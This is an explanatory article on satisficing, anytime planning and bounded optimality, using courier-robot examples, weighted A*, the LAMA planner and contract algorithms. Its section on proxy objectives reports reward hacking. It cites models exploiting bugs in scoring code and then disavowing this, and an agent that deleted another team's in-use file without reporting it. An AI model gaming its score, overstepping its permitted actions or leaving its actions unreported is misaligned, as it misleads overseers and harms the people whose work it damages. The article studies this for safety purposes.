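# Satisficing, anytime planning and bounded optimality in AI, and what they offer for safer agents

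## What do satisficing, anytime computation and bounded optimality mean?

Satisficing, anytime computation and bounded optimality are three ideas about how an agent should decide what to do when it cannot work out the best action in the time it has. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, developed satisficing in the 1940s and 1950s to describe how people in organisations choose. Computer scientists developed the other two in the 1980s and 1990s for machines that had to act before they had finished computing. Since about 2015, AI safety researchers have taken up related ideas to build agents that do not push an objective to its extreme.

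### A courier with a parcel

A robot courier has a parcel to deliver in Manhattan, a task close to the one that Boddy and Dean set in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (1989). The sooner the parcel arrives, the better. Utility is a number that expresses such a preference: each possible outcome gets a score, and better outcomes get higher scores. Let the robot's utility be minus the number of minutes until delivery. It knows two routes. The tunnel road takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes when there is a jam, while the avenue always takes 30. The robot does not know today's traffic, so it compares expected utilities. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

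- tunnel road: 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−60) = −28
- avenue: −30

A maximiser is an agent that picks the option it expects to score highest on its objective, so it takes the tunnel road. Satisficing means accepting an option that meets a preset standard, called the aspiration level, instead of looking for the best one. If the aspiration level is an expected journey of 35 minutes or less, a satisficing robot that looks at the avenue first takes it without examining the tunnel road.

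So far the example has assumed that planning takes no time. Suppose the robot could find a 25-minute route by comparing every street on its map, but the comparison takes ten minutes. The parcel then arrives after 35 minutes, later than if the robot had set off down the avenue at once. Boddy and Dean describe the same trade-off. Planning a tour that avoids the Lincoln Tunnel at rush hour probably saves more time than it takes, but refining the path to an address straight down Fifth Avenue may not.

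An anytime algorithm suits this situation. Its user can stop it early, and its answer tends to improve with time. The robot could begin with any route at all, keep improving it, and leave with the best one so far once more planning no longer pays. (Finding that moment takes a performance profile, a curve of the expected quality of the answer at each running time.)

Bounded optimality is a property of the program that chooses a courier's routes. A program is boundedly optimal if it is the best one that the agent's machine can run in a given range of environments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in *Defining Intelligence* that such a machine "can only do a certain amount of computation before the world changes". The best program may be a short list of rules of thumb if the courier has a slow chip, or a careful planner if the chip is faster.

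### Why perfect rationality is out of reach

The classical standard is stricter. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. The agent need not be omniscient. A robot that takes the tunnel road and meets a jam it could not have known about has still chosen rationally. Acting optimally at every instant is difficult because computing a choice takes time, and the agent is already doing something during that time, even if it is only standing still. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments.

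They also describe a weaker standard, calculative rationality, which an agent meets if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to deliberate. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move. In their view, much of AI theory had aimed at calculative rationality, and people building working systems had to use trial and error to make them fast enough.

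When a machine has a deadline, a correct answer can lose its value by arriving late. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988), which coined the term "anytime algorithms", describes a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, so the robot has more time for some than for others. Longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but a procedure that needs a fixed amount of time runs out of time when the belt is busy and leaves time unused when it is quiet. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is of little use.

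### Simon's alternative

Simon came to the problem through city administration. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he recalled a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two bodies seemed to agree on the aims of the programme, yet they argued continually over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervision. The answer in Simon's economics textbooks was to move money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each brought the same benefit. The two heads could not do this, because nobody could measure the benefit of a dollar spent on either. They also thought of playgrounds differently, one as green spaces in a crowded city and the other as places where children played under adult guidance.

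Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) grew out of this puzzle. The classical model of choice, as Simon summarised it, requires a person to know every alternative and its consequences, to be certain how they will value those consequences now and later, and to have a single scale on which to compare them. People in organisations meet none of these requirements in full. Simon later acknowledged that the book had mostly described what bounded rationality lacks, and that two papers from 1955 and 1956 took the first steps towards a positive account of how people choose.

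In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon reduced payoffs to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The chooser examines alternatives one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one, which can greatly shorten the search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. In the two positions he tried, a player who looks only for a move that leads to a clearly won position could choose after examining fewer than 100 continuations. The aspiration level, which is the lowest payoff that counts as satisfactory, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a chooser who finds nothing acceptable will tend to find something acceptable later.

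An obvious objection to satisficing is that someone selling a house may regard $15,000 as acceptable, but $25,000 is still better than $16,000, so a rational seller would hold out for it. Simon answered that offers often come in sequence, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. An appendix to the paper shows that the best acceptance price for a given day equals the expected sale price if the seller refuses that day and sets the best acceptance prices from then on. Satisficing then looks like maximisation that takes the prospects of further search into account, which is roughly how the economist George Stigler treated search in 1961. Simon accepted the formal equivalence but denied that real sellers could do the calculation, because it needs almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers.

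In the same appendix, if several offers above the acceptance price arrive on one day, the seller takes the highest. This matters for safety because it shows that Simon's seller uses the acceptance price to limit search and has no objection to a large gain.

Simon later named the distinction behind this work in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Substantive rationality is about how well a choice suits the agent's goals under the given conditions. Procedural rationality is about the quality of the deliberation that produced the choice. A lucky guess can be an excellent choice reached through poor deliberation. Simon's example was the travelling-salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of places, which a courier with many parcels also faces. A round trip through 15 places can take more than 43 billion different orders. A courier who has to leave soon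 needs an efficient procedure for finding a good tour, and for large problems a theory that merely prescribes the shortest one doesn't help.

Simon noted in his Nobel lecture that people can satisfice either by looking for a satisfactory solution in a realistic picture of the world or by finding the optimum for a simplified one. An agent that does the second still maximises within its simplified picture, and it can make serious mistakes about whatever the simplification left out.

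### Proxy objectives and reward hacking

The courier's score counts only minutes. Its owner also wants the parcel to reach the recipient dry and unbroken, without anyone getting hurt. Minimizing minutes is a proxy objective, a measurable goal given to a system in place of what its designers want. If the clock stops when the parcel crosses the property line, the robot can save a minute by throwing it over the fence. Scoring well on a proxy objective while failing at what the designers want is called reward hacking.

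There is a formal version, due to Skalse and colleagues (2022), which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates. Call a rule for behaviour a policy, and write J for its expected score on the true objective and Ĵ for its expected score on the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′) while J(π) < J(π′).

Throwing the parcel and handing it over are such a pair. Many practical measures are hackable by this test, since one bad reversal in the ranking is enough. Whether an agent finds such a reversal depends largely on how hard it searches. A robot that compares three ordinary routes will probably never consider throwing the parcel over the fence. One that compares a million possible behaviours will favour those with the highest scores, some of which score highly only because the measure is wrong about them.

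*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For language models, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and many other qualities into one reward score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same mark. Training then pushes the model towards whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. The survey predicts that the problem will grow with capability.

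However, errors in a proxy do harm only when they favour the wrong behaviour. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy which overstates the true reward by the same constant everywhere still ranks all options correctly, so an agent can optimise it to any degree without harm. In a production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt that adopted an automated judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate on one of the judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was the actual task, did not change.

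Recent AI agents engage in reward hacking without any prompting from their users. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked, so misunderstanding what users want is a poor explanation. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios, which Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent tasked with freeing space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. One of the strongest models available had the lowest rate, so greater capability does not by itself mean more frequent hacking.

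The safety concern is what happens when such an agent has more power than a courier. A high score also hides the failure from anyone watching only the score.

### Three things that "good enough" can limit

An agent can stop short of the maximum in at least three ways. A deliberation limit caps how much it computes before it acts. An outcome target caps how much of its objective it tries to achieve. A selection limit caps how far its choices may depart from a reference pattern of behaviour, or base distribution, such as a record of what human couriers do. The courier can have any one of these limits without the other two.

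If the robot has two seconds to plan and no other restriction, it still takes the fastest delivery it has found, however strange. Two seconds on a fast chip may be plenty of time to discover the fence, and each improvement in hardware weakens the limit.

Now suppose the robot can plan all night but gets full marks for any delivery by noon, so it has no reason to save minutes. A route through a hospital's emergency entrance would also meet that target, and the target gives the robot no reason to prefer the street. If the robot maximises its probability of arriving by noon, it may even put considerable effort into removing the last small risk of being late.

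With only a selection limit, the owner records a thousand trips by human couriers and restricts the robot to the routes and delivery methods in the record. The robot may compute for any length of time and take the fastest recorded option, but it can't use manoeuvres that no courier tried. If a few couriers threw parcels over fences, though, throwing is still available, and a robot that takes the fastest recorded method will choose it. Wahi makes the general point that a small change in behaviour can be enough to concentrate on an exploit that is already close to the starting point.

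A budget is not necessarily a selection limit. A developer might cap the number of edits to a model's prompt to keep its behaviour close to normal, but as Wahi notes, one added line can change behaviour a great deal and a long addition may hardly change it. Best-of-n sampling has a budget that limits both computation and selection. A program draws n answers from a base model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The number n limits computation and also keeps the resulting behaviour within log n − (n − 1)/n of the base model, or about 1.8 for 16 samples, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. This bound holds because every candidate comes from the base model. Capping computing time gives no such guarantee for a planner that composes its own candidates.

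Anytime algorithms and bounded optimality concern limits on deliberation. A bounded-optimal courier still maximizes its expected score, but only over the programs its chip can run. Satisficing is harder to classify. The aspiration level is a standard for the result, but Simon introduced it to end the search. It doesn't cap the search, though, because an agent with a high standard and poor luck keeps looking until it finds something good enough or lowers the standard.

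### From Simon to the first safety papers

Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, after *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and his papers of 1955 and 1956, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. In 1971, I. J. Good described a kind of rationality that takes into account the time and effort spent deliberating. The main work in AI came from Eric Horvitz (1987), Dean and Boddy (1988), Russell and Eric Wefald (1989 and 1991), Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein (1991), and Russell and Subramanian (1995). The early safety papers came about twenty years later. Jessica Taylor wrote about quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the better part of a base distribution, in 2015, and Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote about reward hacking and other safety problems in 2016.

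## When can a search stop at the first acceptable solution?

A search can stop at the first acceptable solution without losing anything if all acceptable solutions are equally good. For example, someone trying keys in a lock can stop at the first one that opens the door. Geiger and Barnett (1991), in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, give the example of a theorem prover that will take any acceptable proof, even a long one. In such cases, the only thing left to reduce is the effort of searching. More often, some solutions are better than others, and the searcher needs a standard for which ones are acceptable.

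### The cheapest order in which to look

Herbert Simon and the statistician Joseph Kadane studied searches in which any solution will do in *Optimal Problem-Solving Search: All-or-None Solutions* (1975). Their example was a hunt for buried treasure that ends when the digger finds one chest. Chests lie at some of several sites, and the digger knows how likely each site is to hold one and what it costs to dig there. If the digger can visit the sites in any order, and the result at one site carries no information about the others, the average cost is lowest when the digger divides each site's probability of success by its cost and works from the highest ratio to the lowest.

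Say that site A has a probability of 0.5 and costs 10 to dig, while site B has a probability of 0.2 and costs 2. A is the likelier site, but its ratio is 0.05 and B's is 0.1. Whichever site comes first, the digger pays for the other only if the first is empty:

- B first: 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10
- A first: 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11

Geiger and Barnett prove the rule by swapping neighbours. If sites i and j are next to each other in the search order, swapping them leaves the expected cost of all the other digs unchanged, so only their own costs matter. The pair costs cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ with i first and cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)cᵢ with j first. The first sum is smaller exactly when pᵢ/cᵢ is greater than pⱼ/cⱼ. Swapping therefore lowers the expected cost whenever a site comes just before one with a higher ratio, and repeated swaps sort the whole list from highest ratio to lowest.

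The rule also holds when exactly one of several boxes contains the object, so that each empty box makes the others more likely to contain it. *Optimal Detection Search* (Kadane and Simon, 1975) covers both kinds of search with one theorem. The searcher can use the original probabilities throughout, without recalculating the ratios after each failure.

Ranking single digs by their ratios can give a poor order when some digs must come before others. For example, a new site C might have two layers. The top layer costs 2 and has a probability of 0.05, a ratio of 0.025. The layer beneath it costs 3 and has a probability of 0.6, a ratio of 0.2, but the digger can reach it only through the top one. A digger who compares only the digs now within reach will choose B, then A, then C, at an average cost of 11.94. Treating the two layers as one dig gives a better order. Together they cost 2 + 0.95 ×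 3 = 4.85 on average and succeed with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62, so their joint ratio is about 0.128. The digger therefore starts with C, and the average cost falls to 8.65.

Geiger and Barnett turn this into an algorithm. It finds the dig with the highest ratio anywhere. If nothing lies above it, that dig goes next in the order. Otherwise the algorithm merges it with the dig directly above, works out their joint ratio and starts again. The algorithm also handles digs that reveal there is nothing further down, but it requires each dig to have at most one dig directly above it. Kadane and Simon's theorem covers any set of ordering constraints, and the optimal policy is always to begin with the block of digs that has the best joint ratio. But finding that block can be very hard. Orponen and Greiner (1990), in *On the Sample Complexity of Finding Good Search Strategies*, note that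 the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. If a solution needs several parts at once, such as a proof that depends on two lemmas, the best order may also depend on what the search has found so far.

All of this assumes that the searcher knows the probabilities. Orponen and Greiner worked out how many trials are enough to estimate them: 2(nC/ε)² ln(2n/δ) for each unknown probability, where n is the number of unknowns, C the maximum cost of a full search, ε the acceptable excess over the lowest average cost, and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. For A and B, an excess of 0.5 and a risk of 5% require about 20,000 trial digs per site. This is a worst-case figure. In practice far fewer should be enough, because small errors in the probabilities can change which order looks best but change the average cost very little. If B's true probability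 were 0.09, the best order would start with A. A digger who still believed it was 0.2 would start with B, at an average cost of 11.1 instead of 11.

### Where an aspiration level comes from

The treasure hunt has a built-in standard, since a hole either contains a chest or doesn't. When solutions differ in quality, the simplest way to set an aspiration level is to fix a standard in advance, such as a delivery deadline or a maximum price. The searcher doesn't need to know what else is available, but may search forever if no solution meets the standard.

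A searcher can correct a bad standard by raising it after success and lowering it after failure, as in Simon's 1955 model. In *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (2007), the philosopher Werner Callebaut traces the idea to the psychologist Kurt Lewin and others. Some learning algorithms for bandit problems and reinforcement learning adjust their aspiration levels in a similar way. With a moving standard, the result depends on the order in which the options happen to appear. Suppose the standard starts at 95 and drops by 10 after each rejection. A searcher who meets options worth 70, 72 and 75 accepts the third, but rejects all three if they arrive as 70, 75 and 72.

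An aspiration level can also come from an optimal stopping calculation, in which the searcher accepts an option once another look is expected to gain less than it costs. Let each look cost 2 and turn up an option whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A searcher who already holds an option worth r has a (100 − r)/100 chance of finding a better one, and the improvement averages (100 − r)/2. Another look therefore gains (100 − r)²/200 on average. This equals the cost of 2 when r is 80, so 80 is the right standard. Other standards do worse:

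| Aspiration level | Average number of looks | Average value accepted | Average value minus search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

Here, setting the standard 15 too high does far more damage than setting it 20 too low. A designer who is unsure of the right level has some reason to err on the low side, at least when the options are like these.

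The derived level also depends on what a look costs. If the cost falls from 2 to 0.02, the right standard rises from 80 to 98, and if looking is free the searcher should hold out for the best option there is. A preset level of 80 stays at 80 on any hardware. This matters for an agent that is supposed to refrain from extremes, because a standard based on search costs will rise towards the maximum as computation gets cheaper. (Applied to a performance profile, the same comparison of gain and cost determines when to stop an anytime algorithm.)

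### Is satisficing only optimisation with search costs?

The calculation above supports an argument that the political scientist Jonathan Bendor called the "hallway syllogism" and rejected. As Callebaut retells it, the argument is that bounded rationality amounts to satisficing, and satisficing is merely a theory of search that accounts for the resources computation uses, so bounded rationality is a small adjustment to the theory of optimal search. Simon had accepted the formal equivalence but doubted that real people could do the calculation.

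The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer built on that doubt. In Callebaut's account, Gigerenzer replies that including search costs makes a model more realistic, but having the chooser calculate the best stopping point does not. Each added constraint makes the mathematics harder, so the supposedly limited chooser has to solve a harder problem than the original one, and the economist modelling the chooser needs to be cleverer too.

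The economist Sidney Winter had made a related objection in 1964. To search optimally, a person must first learn the probabilities, recognise what type of search problem it is and pick a procedure. These tasks also take effort, so an optimiser would have to decide how much effort to spend on them, then how much to spend on that decision, and so on without end. The social theorist Jon Elster added that nobody had shown that the errors shrink from one level of decision to the next. Calculation has to stop somewhere with an unsupported choice, and Elster thought it might as well stop close to the action itself.

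Callebaut agrees with Gigerenzer and extends the reply with arguments from biology. Simon compared bounded rationality to a pair of scissors, with the chooser's abilities as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. Bendor illustrates this by comparing noughts and crosses with chess. Classical game theory puts both in the same class, as finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. Adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so theories of optimal and limited play predict the same moves. In chess the predictions differ, and knowing whether the player is a novice or an expert helps to predict the moves. Callebaut also cites research on animal foraging, in which more data contradict the predictions of optimal behaviour than support them. Modellers can often restore the fit by adding a factor, but a model with enough adjustable factors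 will fit nearly anything. Callebaut grants that this danger is not limited to optimisation models.

The economist Herbert Gintis, defending optimisation theory, called it "quite misplaced" to accuse the theory of assuming that information processing costs nothing. Callebaut treats this defence as patching a failed theory. That seems too hasty, because any optimal stopping calculation explicitly includes the cost of examining another option. The objection about endless regress is stronger. If optimisation theory is meant to describe how people choose, I find no good reply to that objection in the optimisers' arguments that Callebaut reports.

 

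The regress is less of a problem for the designer of a machine. A designer can take plenty of time to work out the threshold of 80 once, then install it in a program that only compares each option with 80, so the program itself faces no regress. The designer still has to know how the options are distributed and can get this wrong, with the consequences shown in the table.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian approached the question as designers and objected that Simon had left no general prescriptive framework. The ratio rule gives the order of search when any solution will do, and a stopping calculation gives the threshold for accepting a solution when the probabilities are known. Neither is a general method for building an agent that faces many kinds of problem on one machine. They proposed bounded optimality to fill this gap.

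### Weighted A* and a standard relative to the best

An aspiration level can also be relative. A courier might accept any route that takes at most one and a half times as long as the fastest, without knowing how long the fastest takes. Weighted A*, a search method that Ira Pohl introduced in 1970, can guarantee a route within that limit.

Weighted A* is a variant of A*, a standard algorithm for finding lowest-cost paths. For each point n that it has reached, A* stores g, the cost of the best known path from the start to n, and h, an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal, such as the time a straight road would take. A* repeatedly picks the point with the lowest g + h and expands it by looking at the points one step further on. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete path that A* picks has the lowest possible cost. Weighted A* instead picks the point with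 the lowest g + w·h, where w is greater than 1. The extra weight favours points that seem close to the goal, so the search often finishes after far fewer expansions.

The solution costs at most w times the optimum. To see why, suppose the fastest route takes 20 minutes and w is 1.5. Until the program picks a complete route, some junction on the fastest route is still waiting for expansion. Let it be 8 minutes from the start and 12 from the goal, with an estimate h of 10 minutes. Its score is 8 + 1.5 × 10 = 23. At the goal h is zero, so a complete route's score is simply its length, and the program will not pick one longer than 23 minutes while this junction is waiting. For any such junction,

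g + w·h ≤ w(g + h) ≤ w × (cost of the best route),

so no route that the program returns can take longer than 1.5 × 20 = 30 minutes. The second inequality depends on h not being an overestimate. As the figure of 23 suggests, the actual result is often well inside the limit.

Anytime Repairing A* (Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, 2003) turns weighted A* into an anytime algorithm. It starts with a large w to return a first path quickly, then lowers w and searches again until w reaches 1 or time runs out. To avoid repeating much of the work in each search, it keeps the costs it has found and a list of the points whose g has dropped since their last expansion. When w falls, it re-sorts the waiting points by their new scores and continues. It expands each point at most once per round, and the path it returns still costs at most the current w times the optimum.

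On a small grid with obstacles, Likhachev and colleagues lowered w from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 1. The three rounds expanded 13, 1 and 9 cells, 23 in total. Three separate searches would have expanded 48, and a single search for the optimal path expands 20. The algorithm can also report a tighter limit than w on how much more its path costs than the optimal one. If the best path so far costs 27 and the lowest g + h among the points still to be processed is 20, then no path can cost less than 20, so the current path costs at most 1.35 times the optimum.

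The gains were larger on robots. For a simulated arm with six joints and over three billion possible states, the algorithm found a first plan in about 0.05 seconds at w = 3, while a search for the optimal plan ran out of memory. In a harder version, where moving the joints near the base was penalized more heavily, the algorithm took 11.7 seconds to find a plan guaranteed to be within a factor of 4.5 of optimal, while a series of separate searches took 27.4 minutes. An outdoor robot had its first plan after 0.556 seconds and could start moving immediately, whereas finding the optimal plan first would have taken 11.2 seconds. By 25 seconds, the robot was well along its route and its plan had become optimal.

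Later methods often find better paths sooner. *Triangle Search* (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that explores one more point at every depth in each round. It beat Anytime Repairing A* on most of the paper's tests, but did badly on a puzzle about sorting a stack of 50 pancakes, where good estimates lead almost straight to a deep solution. At least one version of Anytime Repairing A* solved every instance of that puzzle before triangle search solved any.

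### LAMA and the planning competition

Researchers in automated planning give "satisficing" their own meaning. A planner is a program that receives a description of a starting state, a goal and the available actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) defines satisficing planning as planning in which any valid plan counts as a solution, even if it is not optimal. The International Planning Competition, which began in 1998, has a satisficing track, which a planner named LAMA won in 2008.

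*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a planner that looks for landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. To deliver a parcel by van, for example, the parcel has to be in the van at some point. LAMA gives priority to states in which many landmarks have already been reached, and combines this with a second estimate of the distance to the goal. Its first search ignores the cost of the path so far and tries to reach the goal as fast as possible. It then runs weighted A* with decreasing weights, restarting from the initial state whenever it finds a better plan, until it runs out of time or states to search.

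The guarantee of weighted A* doesn't hold for LAMA, though. LAMA's estimates add one unit per action to the action's cost, so that the search doesn't get stuck exploring free actions that bring it no closer to the goal. In one competition domain, where nearly all actions are free, the estimate can be well above the true remaining cost, and the proof fails. LAMA's plans are good in practice, but w doesn't bound how far their cost can exceed the optimum.

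The 2008 competition set 270 tasks with 30 minutes for each. A planner received c\*/c points for a task, where c is the cost of its plan and c\* the cost of the best known plan. Matching the best plan earns 1 point, a plan that costs twice as much earns 0.5, and no plan earns 0. Richter and Westphal recalculated the scores with newer best plans, and reran LAMA to see what it would have scored with its first plans alone. Dividing the score by the number of tasks solved gives the average quality of the plans:

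| Planner | Tasks solved | Score | Score per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 251 | 227 | 0.90 |
| LAMA, first plans only (rerun) | 252 | 182 | 0.72 |
| Organisers' baseline, which ignores costs | 227 | 169 | 0.74 |
| Best rival that takes costs into account | 225 | 162 | 0.72 |

The scoring rewards plan quality. Continued search cannot add to the number of tasks solved, so the 45 points between LAMA's first and final plans come entirely from lower-cost plans. Stopping at the first valid plan would lose about a fifth of LAMA's score. This is hardly satisficing in Simon's sense, because the score has no threshold for a good enough plan, and each reduction in cost raises the score until the plan matches the best one known. But solving one more task is still worth more than most improvements. A plan at five times the best cost earns 0.2 points, whereas cutting a plan's cost from 1.1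 times the best to the best adds only 0.09.

Looking for any plan first and improving it afterwards worked better than looking for a low-cost plan from the start. The baseline beat every entrant that took action costs into account except LAMA. Richter and Westphal found the same pattern in their own experiments. With landmarks switched off, a version of LAMA that ignored costs solved all 30 tasks in an elevator domain, while a version guided purely by costs solved 15.

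The organisers later separated these aims. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) gives the goal of the satisficing track as a high-quality plan, again scored by c\*/c. A separate agile track rewards speed alone, so stopping at the first solution is the right policy there. A plan found within a second earns 1 point, one found after about 17 seconds earns half a point, and one found after 300 seconds earns nothing. LAMA ran in both tracks as a baseline, 15 years after its win. It came fourth in the satisficing track with 68.76 points against the winner's 71.86. In the agile track, its first search alone scored 40.28 against the winner's 40.25. The International Planning Competition kept the same division into optimal, satisficing and agile tracks for numeric planning in 2026.

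LAMA's lasting success raised the question of whether the field had progressed at all. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 planners from 1998 to 2023 on modern computers and counted the tasks each solved. The 2011 version of LAMA solved 781 and Levitron, from 2023, solved 953, so the field has progressed steadily. The count ignores plan quality because many of the early planners were not built to optimize it.

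Corrêa and colleagues used the same measure to compare LAMA's first search with language models. On 360 new tasks, GPT-5 solved 205 and LAMA, running on a single processor core, solved 204. When the researchers replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, GPT-5 solved only 152, while LAMA, which does not use the meaning of names, still solved 204.

### Costs that the function leaves out

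The guarantee of weighted A* applies to cost as the designer has defined it. Likhachev and colleagues wanted their outdoor robot to keep its distance from obstacles, so they assigned a high cost to crossing the area around each one, and these costs were the only way safety affected the plan.

A good-enough planner may accept such a penalty where an optimal planner would avoid it. Suppose a detour around an obstacle costs 100, while the direct path costs 60 plus a penalty of 80 for passing close by. An optimal planner takes the detour. With w = 2.5, the guarantee allows any plan that costs up to 250, including the direct path at 140. A designer who wants to rule out the direct path has to forbid the zone near the obstacle or make the penalty much larger.

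If the designer forgets the penalty, the direct path costs 60 and the detour still costs 100. An optimal planner then takes the direct path, which passes close to the obstacle. A planner with w = 2.5 may return either path, because w only limits how much worse than the optimum the result can be, and both paths cost less than the limit of 150. The guarantee does not favour the safer path. Given enough time, Anytime Repairing A* lowers w to 1 and also takes the direct path.

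## How does an anytime algorithm know when to stop?

An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment, but to choose the right moment it needs a forecast of how much the answer will improve with more time and a measure of how much the delay matters. Anytime Repairing A\*, for example, has neither, so it may keep improving a delivery robot's route even when the robot would have delivered its parcel sooner by leaving with an earlier version.

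### The performance profile

An anytime algorithm's performance profile is a forecast, a curve of the expected quality of its answer at each running time. Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, give an example in which quality starts at 0 and reaches 1 − e^(−0.2t) after t units of time, say seconds. Each second subtracts 0.02 from the answer's value. The slope of the curve, 0.2e^(−0.2t), falls to 0.02 after 11.5 seconds, and from then on another second subtracts more value than it adds. Stopping there gives a quality of 0.90, minus 0.23 for the time used, for a net value of 0.67. Running for 20 seconds raises the quality to 0.98 but lowers the net value to 0.58.

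Developers usually build the curve by running the algorithm on many sample problems and recording how the quality of the answer changes over time. The measure of quality depends on the task. A route gets better as its length approaches that of the shortest route. A diagnosis can become more certain or more specific. For example, a program might first find that an injury is penetrating and later that a sharp instrument caused it.

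Dean and Boddy introduced performance profiles in 1988. Eric Horvitz had described a nearly identical idea, "flexible computation", a year earlier, and made more use of probability and utility theory. Dean and Boddy wanted to use the profiles to decide how a robot should divide its thinking between several events it expects, which is a harder problem than deciding when to stop.

Suppose the first of two objects on the conveyor belt will reach the end in four seconds and the second in six. Dean and Boddy's scheduler works backwards from the last deadline. The final two seconds can only go to the second object. The scheduler cuts the first four seconds into thin slices and gives each slice to the object whose curve is steeper at that point. If every curve has diminishing returns, meaning each extra second adds no more than the one before, thin enough slices bring the division as close as desired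 to the best possible one.

The method assumes that switching between tasks adds no overhead, that the response to one object does not change the value of the response to another, and that further thinking never makes a response worse. Dean and Boddy thought the second assumption would be difficult to relax. They also noted that the third can fail when a robot reasons from old sensor readings, because the world may have changed in the meantime.

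### The price of not knowing the deadline

Some algorithms have a performance profile but give no useful answer if they stop early. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein named them contract algorithms in 1991, because they must be given their running time in advance. An interruptible algorithm can give an answer whenever it is interrupted. A route planner that divides the city into a grid is a contract algorithm if it picks the finest grid it can search before the deadline. Given ten minutes, it uses a fine grid and finds a good route, but it may have no route if the user interrupts it after nine.

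Contract algorithms are often easier to write, so Russell and Zilberstein looked for a general way to make them interruptible. Their solution is to run the algorithm again and again, with contracts of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and to keep the answer from the longest contract that has finished. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract ends, when the program has spent the time but has no result from it:

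| Interruption just before the end of the contract of length | Time elapsed | Longest finished contract | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

Just before the contract of length 2ᵏ ends, the elapsed time is 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 and the longest finished contract has length 2ᵏ⁻¹. The ratio of elapsed time to contract length is 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which approaches 4 but never reaches it. At any time t after the first contract, the program has an answer at least as good as a contract of length t/4 would give. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as the original algorithm would on the original machine if given the deadline in advance.

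Doubling is the best rate of growth. If each contract is b times as long as the one before, the worst ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is lowest at b = 2, where it equals 4, and is 4.5 at both b = 1.5 and b = 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no schedule on a single processor can have a ratio below 4, even if its growth rate varies. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), doubling schedules are the only ones that achieve a ratio of 4, under very mild assumptions.

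More processors reduce the penalty. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, deal out the contracts to m processors in turn and make each contract (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the last. With two processors, the first runs contracts of length 1, 3, 9 and so on, while the second runs contracts √3 times as long. The worst-case ratio is

(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m,

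and Bernstein and colleagues proved that no schedule does better. The ratio is 4 for one processor, 2.6 for two, 1.4 for ten and 1.06 for a hundred. With enough processors, an algorithm loses almost nothing by not knowing its deadline.

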